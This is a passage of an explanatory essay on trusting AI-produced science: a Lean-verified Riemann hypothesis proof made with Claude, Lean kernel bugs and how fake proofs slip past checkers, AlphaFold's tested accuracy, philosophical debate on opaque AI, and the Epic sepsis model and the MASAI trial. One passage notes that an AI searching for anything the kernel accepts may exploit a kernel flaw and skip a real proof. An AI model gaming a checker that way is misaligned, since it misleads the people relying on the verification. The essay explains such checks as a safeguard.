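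Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He too relied on the Lean code to settle any doubt.

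### When referees could not be sure

Mathematicians normally rely on referees, experts who read a proof before a journal publishes it, because no researcher can personally verify every result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck".

Referees had already struggled to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof, which depended on long computer calculations, in 1998. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and declared themselves "99%" sure it was correct, according to Xataka, a Spanish technology site. Dissatisfied, Hales announced a project in January 2003 to have a computer check the whole argument, and he and his collaborators finished it in August 2014.

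James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, gave almost the same figure for Alpöge's proof when it appeared. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which he said he was "98 or 99 percent certain". A 1% doubt matters more here than it did for the Kepler conjecture, because hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. If it were false, all the results that depend on it would lose their support at once.

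### How Lean checks a proof

Proving a theorem in Lean begins with a *formal statement*, the theorem written as code. Lean treats the statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof is any object that fits the description. For instance, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If *f* is such a function and *a* is a proof of A, applying *f* to *a* gives a proof of B. A program can confirm this by checking that *f* accepts proofs of A and that *a* is one.

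The complete object is the *proof term*, and in a long proof it contains an enormous number of steps of this kind. People and AI systems rarely write proof terms directly. They write shorter instructions, and a large part of Lean, the elaborator, turns these into a proof term. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks every step of it. A mistake in the instructions or the elaborator may produce a faulty term, but the kernel should reject it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, notes from a course at MIT, describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms, a design that suits AI because the kernel's verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. (Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover, can do without a full written proof.)

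The kernel confirms only that a conclusion follows from the axioms the proof uses, and Lean lets anyone add axioms. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis itself an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps in an unfinished proof, and treats it as an axiom too. Reviewers therefore list every axiom that a theorem depends on. They normally permit only three:

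- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- one can choose an object from any collection that is not empty;
- objects that a proof groups together as equivalent become equal in the resulting collection of groups.

Ordinary mathematics uses all of these without comment.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. It presents a tiny fake proof of the theorem that earns the blue ticks Lean's editor normally shows beside a finished proof. The fake exploited a flaw in how Lean handles text, not a flaw in the kernel. It could be detected because its list of axioms included one outside the permitted three.

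A file can also redefine notation so that a trivial claim looks like a famous one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, recommends a tool named comparator for any proof whose author might be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where its code can do no harm, and exports the proof term as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proof's statement matches the trusted one, including every definition behind it, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can then run the proof through several kernels, written independently by different programmers in different languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

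### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, had published a checklist eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Xataka gives his four questions for any proof that somebody describes as verified in Lean:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

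Only people can answer the question about the statement, since Lean has no way of knowing what anybody meant by it. Here they had a good deal of help. The statement comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and other people had put it there before the proof existed, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. It fits on one line. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ one at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.)

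The line is short, but its meaning depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. If a mistake in that definition made the function nonzero everywhere, the hypothesis would be trivially true. A reader can rule this out without studying the definition. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals Riemann's sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1 and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function has both properties.

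Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did much of the remaining checking and recorded it on a public page. He compiled all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the code, without an error. He also reported a rebuild of the whole project on a machine with no network connection. According to Enter.co, a Colombian technology site, the rebuilt proof file matched the original in all of its more than 61.5 billion bytes, so the file that the checkers examined does come from the published code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

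Comparator confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. The proof's five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis, depend only on the three standard axioms. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether he could derive a differently worded equivalent of the hypothesis from the proof. This is a sensible precaution, because a mistake in one wording is unlikely to recur in another.

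The independent checkers also accepted the proof. Nanoda took under 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three. Lean4lean stopped on five modules that exceeded its step limit, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

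Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is much stronger evidence than a good test record, but it still depends on an assumption. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction must assume something that Lean's own logic cannot establish. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory is consistent when combined with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets. People who accept the Riemann hypothesis proof also trust the comparator program and its sandbox, and assume that no bug affects all the checkers together.

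### The kernel bug of July 2026

Buzzard had good reason to ask about flaws in Lean. Four months before Alpöge's announcement, the official kernel had accepted a false proof.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The disproof was invalid because it depended on a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a few more lines would have been enough to "prove" or "disprove"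 the Riemann hypothesis.

Comparator did not protect against this bug when it relied on the official kernel. The independent checker nanoda did not have the bug, but it had a different one. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs and pass both checkers. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had recently fixed it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the official notice of the Lean fix, advised people who check untrusted proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

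Independent checkers remain valuable after this episode, but they protect less well against deliberate attacks than against accidents. Suppose that each of four checkers has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting some ordinary faulty proof, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all four accept it is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. But an attacker can write one proof that exploits a different flaw in each checker, so the attack can work if every checker has a flaw the attacker can find. If the chance of that is 10% for each checker, and again independent, the chance that all four have one is one in 10,000. And if the programmers all misunderstood Lean's rules in the same way, four checkers are no better than one.

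*Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one of the independent checkers, explains why it helps to have different programmers write them. Bugs that let false proofs through are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. More testing by the same developer will probably miss them, but someone who writes a checker from scratch has to think through each rule again. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, gives the checkers something like a track record by running them on valid and invalid proofs and ranking them mainly by how few invalid ones they accept.

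AI makes such bugs more worrying, even if nobody intends to cheat, because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a flaw in the kernel before it finds a proof. AI also helps people find the flaws first. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug that July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the developers fixed it on 22 July, and it had not affected proofs checked with comparator.

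If the Riemann hypothesis proof exploits an undiscovered bug, then every checker that accepted it was wrong, including one with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. The proof's length is also weak evidence against an exploit, because a false proof needs only one contradiction and the millions of other lines would be padding.

### Experiment or testimony?

Philosophers began arguing about proofs like this after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer had checked well over a thousand configurations for them, far too much work to repeat by hand. (Formal verification of the theorem came only in 2005, as MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes.)

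Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. Nobody could do that with the proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians accepted the computer's part because they believed the machine and its program were reliable, which is an empirical belief. Tymoczko concluded that the computer run was in effect an experiment, and that the theorem rested partly on experience, as results in physics do.

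Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a colleague named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results whose proofs he says are too long to write out. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, and that if it is more respectable, it is because we have evidence that computers are reliable.

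Tyler Burge, who holds that we are entitled by default to believe testimony, took the opposite view in 1998 and extended that entitlement to computer proofs. An intelligible result normally indicates a rational source, even if that source is the people who built the machine, so we may be entitled to accept it as we accept testimony. We need our eyes to read the result, but we also need them to read a proof on paper, and that doesn't make the paper proof an experiment. Burge held that in both cases perception gives us access to the mathematics but is not part of its justification.

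Mathematicians' checks on Alpöge's proof look much more like Tymoczko's account. They repeated the computation on other machines, isolated one of them from outside interference, compared instruments that different people had built, and had another university replicate the work. Burge could reply that his entitlement disappears when there is a reason for doubt, and that the July bug was such a reason. That is fair, but the entitlement then plays little part in justifying trust in the proof. Claude's bare announcement that it had proved the hypothesis would have been just as intelligible as the kernel's acceptance. Mathematicians had good reason to treat the two differently because they had evidence about how reliable each one is.

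Tymoczko's conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds because, as Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980, ordinary proofs also depend on empirical beliefs, such as the belief that someone did a calculation correctly. The referees of the Kepler proof expressed a belief of this kind when they said they were 99% certain it was correct. Machine checking and refereeing both involve an experiment, but the machine's is easier to repeat.

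### A proof that nobody understands

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that mathematicians think theorems could in principle be deduced by formal logic, although "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place". Bernstein (2025) quotes this passage in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* and shows that such deductions are now often feasible. De Millo and his colleagues thought that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process, in which mathematicians read a proof, explain it to one another and use it in their own work. The Riemann hypothesis now has a formal deduction, but the social process has barely begun. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

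For some purposes, nobody needs to understand Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true, and they can now use those results as unconditional theorems.

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so its truth was not the main reason they valued the problem. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a March interview that they prized it partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Understanding AI, which quotes him, notes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains such ideas. At first glance, Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought its approach was completely different from the one an OpenAI model used in an October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann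 hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that researchers who studied the October proof had found many familiar ideas in it.

Somebody now has to turn the code into an explanation. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly". His note mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, though he later said the number was a joke. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thinks mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. In Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it, and says understanding it could lead to new conjectures and even new fields.

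The certificate will not cover that explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the paper with its Lean code and found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone studying the paper would have been reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

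Some mathematicians object to releasing a proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad is not a neutral observer, since he supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, whose unfinished proof of the hypothesis became public the same day. Masullo had worked on the proof for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad considers it credible and without major gaps, but mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages.

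## AlphaFold: predictions spot-checked by experiment

A biologist who wants to know the shape of a protein can often look up a prediction by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that has produced predictions for some 200 million proteins. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis proof, these predictions come with no certificate. A laboratory can test one by working out the protein's shape experimentally, but that often takes months or years, so nobody will ever test most of them. The biologist has to judge each prediction by how accurate similar predictions have been when tested.

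### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues*, that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can easily read the sequence of residues from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that the shapes of around 100,000 proteins were known, compared with the sequences of billions. Their program, AlphaFold2, predicts the shape of a 384-residue chain in about a minute.

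In X-ray crystallography, one of the main experimental methods, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it. They use the way the rays scatter to compute a map of where the electrons are, then build a model of the atoms that fits the map. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that AlphaFold2 learned from.

AlphaFold2 first compares a protein's sequence with related sequences, mostly from other organisms. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so residues that change together are probably close together. The program uses these patterns to place every atom, then refines the result by running it through the network again.

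AlphaFold's developers designed the network, but they can't trace why the trained version puts a particular atom in a particular place. Jumper and colleagues converted the network's internal state into a structure at 192 successive stages. For some proteins the final shape appeared almost at once, while for one coronavirus protein the network kept rearranging the pieces until near the end. These structures show how a prediction develops, but not what in the training data led to it or whether it is right.

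### The CASP test

In the early 1990s, protein structure prediction seemed to be advancing rapidly, but some of the reported successes may have been for proteins whose structures the researchers already knew. To test prediction methods fairly, a group led by John Moult started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect the sequences of dozens of proteins of the kind biologists want predictions for, whose structures nobody has published yet, and teams predict the structures. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

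CASP's main score lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each residue is from its true position, using one carbon atom to mark the place. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, written Å), P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, the score is

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 70% of its residues within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 87.5. A more or less random shape scores about 20, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

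In 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best of its rivals scored below 60. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors, recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the results looked too good. Nick Grishin, another assessor, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

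Lupas and colleagues could find out by using a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had failed to solve its structure for almost ten years, because X-ray data lack a piece of information that researchers must supply by other means, such as a good enough model of the protein. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have leaked. The team added the protein to the contest, and AlphaFold2's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure readily. The other teams' predictions had roughly the right overall shape but too many local errors to work well for this. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, other laboratories have since solved structures in the same way, including some for which every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

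### A confidence score for every residue

AlphaFold2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates LDDT, a measure of accuracy that researchers can calculate only when they have the real structure. To calculate it, they take all pairs of atoms that are near each other in the real structure and find the percentage whose distance the prediction gets right to within 0.5 Å. They repeat this for 1, 2 and 4 Å and average the four percentages.

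*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the estimate comes from a part of the network that learned to predict the LDDT from examples with known crystal structures. That part makes the same prediction for new proteins. DeepMind describes scores of 90 or more as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and below 50 as very low.

Since the score comes from the same network as the structure, it would be worth no more than Roxanne's fuel gauge if nobody had compared it with anything else. But Jumper and colleagues compared it with the experimental structures of 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data. The best-fitting line was

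LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a confidence score of 90 had an actual accuracy of about 88.6 on average. Individual chains varied a good deal around the line. The correlation was 0.76, which means that the score accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* also reports good calibration for single residues, based on 2.7 million of them.

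A score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. The score concerns only distances between nearby atoms, so both ends of a protein can score above 90 even if AlphaFold2 has put them in the wrong position relative to each other.

### Predictions against experimental maps

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold2's predictions for 102 proteins with electron density maps from crystallography. Researchers usually compare a prediction with the published model, but a mismatch could then come from an error in the model. So they calculated the maps without the published models, using AlphaFold predictions instead, which if anything gave AlphaFold an advantage. The published models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

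They also measured how far each residue was from its position in the published model. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, because proteins are flexible and two good experiments never agree exactly.

| Confidence score | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
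| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Two experiments on the same protein* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

The confidence score clearly works, in that errors become larger and more common as it falls. But one in ten residues with very high confidence was more than 2 Å out of place, more than the width of a carbon atom.

An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it can mislead someone fitting a drug molecule into a pocket on the protein's surface. Drugs often bind to *side chains*, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the main chain. Among side chains with a confidence score of at least 70, 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data, compared with 2% for pairs of experiments. AlphaFold2 did no better on the residues that biologists care about most. The publications describing these proteins mention 733 residues by name,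 and AlphaFold2 got 53 of them (also 7%) clearly wrong.

If ten side chains line a pocket and each has a 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, assuming the errors are independent. They probably cluster, so the real figure is likely higher. Still, a designer who sees ten high scores should not conclude that the whole pocket is right.

An expert might not notice AlphaFold2's errors either, because they generally look like ordinary pieces of protein. Crystallographers check a model partly by looking for unusual geometry, but the predictions had less of it than the published experimental structures did, with unusual shapes in about 0.2% of side chains compared with 1.5%.

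The 102 proteins were also easier to predict than most. About 86% of their residues scored above 90, but only 36% of residues in human proteins do, and 42% score below 70. If the error rates in the table held for human proteins, a little over 40% of residues would be more than 2 Å out of place, compared with about 13% in the sample. The 40% figure is too pessimistic, because many low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape to predict. Still, the difference shows why a biologist should look at the scores for each protein rather than AlphaFold's overall accuracy.

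### Where current versions fail

CASP has since added molecules and tasks on which AI does worse. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, review CASP16, the 2024 round, in which most teams used some version of AlphaFold. They think the predictions for most single proteins match experiment about as closely as the experiments' accuracy allows. The exceptions are mainly large proteins. Even the best prediction scored below 90 on 21 structures, and only three of those came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* adds that at least one team found the basic fold of every protein, but that incomplete sequences, irregular stretches and shapes that change when another protein binds remain difficult.

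Predictions for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, are much worse. When no similar structure is known, nearly all are poor, and AI does no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures to learn from. Antibodies bound to their targets are also hard to predict, probably because the two molecules did not evolve together, so they have no pattern of matching mutations. Predictions for proteins that switch between several shapes also tend to be poor, although CASP16 tested few of them.

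AlphaFold3, released in 2024, also predicts the structures of RNA, DNA and small molecules, but it still has these weaknesses. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that it beat AlphaFold2 on the easier targets but not on the harder ones. Someone who knew only that AlphaFold had "solved" protein structure, and trusted it as much on an antibody as on other proteins, would make Croesus's mistake of relying on too broad a reference class.

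The experiments can also be wrong. At CASP16, the assessor for one experimental method used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. The next round, CASP17, released its proteins between April and July 2026 and will present its results this December. For the first time, CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* asks teams to estimate the accuracy of their own predictions for RNA and for small molecules bound to proteins, where biologists most need a good confidence score.

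### Koskinen's objection

These tests make it reasonable to rely on many of AlphaFold's predictions. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, however, the usual philosophical account of science cannot explain why such reliance is acceptable. That account, which developed from Hardwig's work on depending on experts, holds that science needs trust and not just reliance. Her argument against applying it to opaque AI runs as follows:

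1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they could not check themselves.
2. This is acceptable only if somebody understands the work, can answer for it, and has earned the trust of others.
3. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results, including the people who built it.
4. So when scientists depend on such a system, there is nobody they can trust in the required way.

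Trust matters in the second step because a colleague can cheat or be careless in ways others may not discover. Colleagues also make value judgments, such as how much risk of a false result to accept. Scientists use training, peer review and detailed records to keep each other honest, but those safeguards only work if the reviewers and record-keepers are trustworthy too.

Ordinary instruments fit this account well. A biologist may not know how an electron microscope works, but the engineers do, and she can trust them. Koskinen thinks opaque AI does not fit, because even its engineers cannot explain why it gives a particular result.

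Koskinen considers the reply that thorough testing is enough. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this view, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that scientists may rely on an opaque program if they have good evidence that it usually gives correct results. The evidence can come from comparing its results with experiments, checking that small changes to the inputs don't greatly change the results, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out who is responsible.

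To show what can go wrong, she cites an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a colourful sticker that makes image-recognition programs report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled a toaster, but might well miss a subtler error, such as AlphaFold2's misplaced side chains.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and a program could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. The philosopher Andy Clark notes that people rely on their memories without monitoring how they work, so perhaps a scientist could rely on AI in the same way. Koskinen replies that science does not accept memory so easily. Historians, for instance, distrust recollections and look for other evidence. However a scientist arrives at a claim, the justification has to be public so that others can examine it, and an opaque program may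 not provide such a justification.

Like Duede, she does not object to using opaque AI to suggest ideas that scientists then test by other means. Lupas and colleagues used AlphaFold2 in roughly this way, since their own X-ray data could show whether the suggested structure was right. Her argument applies when somebody treats an untested prediction as the result.

### Trusting the people who ran the tests

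*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists need good experimental evidence that the system is reliable for the task in question, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers, but do not need to trust anyone who understands what the network has learned.

The second requirement means that Ortmann has not removed the need for trust. A biologist who has never compared a prediction with a map relies on the CASP assessors, on the laboratories that supplied the structures, and on people like Terwilliger. Any of them could have cheated or been careless. But Ortmann requires the trusted person to know only how well the system works and on what, whereas Koskinen's second step requires somebody who understands how it works.

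Ortmann's requirement seems closer to how science already works. In the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *AI is changing science*, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, points out that crystallographers may find the conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully understanding why they work. If Koskinen's requirement ruled out AlphaFold for lacking a full explanation of why it works, it would also rule out some of the crystals used to test AlphaFold.

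The testers are also easier to trust than DeepMind's word would be. CASP16 used structures from 56 research groups in 15 countries, so no single laboratory could have rigged it. The assessors did not know whose predictions they were scoring, and once the structures are public, anyone can repeat the comparison. The value judgments are public too, including the choice of a main score that ignores side chains, so someone who needs accurate side chains can see that they need a different test.

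The testers are less independent than they might be. In July 2025 the news site STAT reported that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year, according to a forum post by boboviz (2025). Blind scoring makes it hard for a sponsor to influence the results, but the organisers also decide what to test. There is no sign that the gift has made them gentler, since their review of CASP16 came out months later and called AI "notably unsuccessful" on RNA. (Other institutions that vouched for machines have done much worse.)

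Part of Koskinen's worry remains. Someone who understands an instrument can often predict failures that testing alone might miss. Jumper and colleagues found by measurement that AlphaFold2 becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and they could only hypothesize about the cause. It may have other such weaknesses on proteins that nobody has tested. The tested proteins also aren't a random sample, because testing requires structures that laboratories can solve. A biologist studying a protein very different from those tested has to extrapolate from the results, and the tests can't fully justify doing so.

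### Are scientists any less opaque?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, attacks Koskinen's second step more directly. Peters distinguishes two ways of taking responsibility for a system. One requires fully understanding how it works inside, and the other requires being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first, which Peters thinks is far too demanding.

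Peters gives the example of a three-year-old boy whose parents are usually liable if he damages something, even though they do not fully understand why he behaves as he does. The example shows that people can be responsible for what they do not understand, but being responsible for damage is different from being able to vouch for a result. The parents' promise to pay for any mistakes would not be a reason to accept the boy's account of an experiment.

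Peters's other example is the scientist. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking, as Koskinen herself says. If taking responsibility for a process required understanding it completely, no researcher could take responsibility for their own conclusions, which is absurd. According to Peters, science uses peer review, training and replication because human minds are opaque, and developers and auditors can check AI in similar ways. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let AI companies avoid responsibility by saying that nobody can answer for a system that nobody understands.

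The comparison with scientists is persuasive about responsibility, but less so about justification. Koskinen argues that a scientist can publish reasons that others can judge, whatever went on in the scientist's head. Peters replies that these reasons are often rationalisations after the fact, and that other programs can produce similar explanations of what an opaque system did. But a rationalisation can still be a good argument. If a crystallographer believes in a structure because of a hunch and then publishes a map that fits it, the map supports the structure regardless of the hunch. An explanation of which inputs most influenced AlphaFold2 would not support its prediction in the same way, because the network may have weighed those inputs badly.

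The public justification for an untested prediction has to be AlphaFold's record on similar proteins, together with the confidence score. Other people can examine this justification, and it is a real one, but it is weaker than a map of the protein itself. Peters's second notion of responsibility calls for much the same justification, because it requires the system to be reliable and somebody has to show that it is. Peters also suggests using transparent models wherever they perform as well. This doesn't help with most proteins, because no other method performs nearly as well as AlphaFold and its relatives, but it is a serious option for RNA.

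Some later work looks beyond individual scientists. The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that what AlphaFold has learned can count as scientific knowledge even if no human can understand it, as long as it plays the right part in the collective work of science. Song, in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, similarly attributes AlphaFold's reliability to how its predictions become entangled with other scientific products and communities. These accounts fit cases where using a prediction also tests it. If a crystallographer starts from a badly wrong prediction, the X-ray data usually won't fit it. But if a biologist copies a predicted structure into a textbook diagram, that use won't reveal a mistake.

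## Medical AI: opaque systems tested on patients

A medical program's mistake may leave a dying patient untreated, whereas a biologist who relies on a wrong AlphaFold prediction usually loses some time. Regulators make companies test new drugs on patients before doctors may prescribe them, but hospitals have often adopted software on much weaker evidence. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alarm before any outsider had tested it. Researchers in Sweden, by contrast, tested AI-supported breast screening on more than 100,000 women in a randomised trial.

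### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many US hospitals use, released a program that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

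*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It reported the program's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

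The program would have raised an alert in 6,971 of the hospital stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the program missed 1,709 of those, about two thirds. Of the alerts, 843, or 12%, were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had given most of these patients antibiotics in time without the program's help. The other 183 had not received them in time, and staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one of them.

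Epic's figures were genuine, but it had scored its program against a poor standard. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who explains that Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and when. He considers those codes too imprecise to matter to patients. The program also used orders for antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the program's score could partly reflect what the doctor already knew.

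Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared. Epic released the new version in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same systems. False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

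### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. Transpara marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Because the assignment was random, a large difference in results between the groups would very probably be due to how radiologists read the scans.

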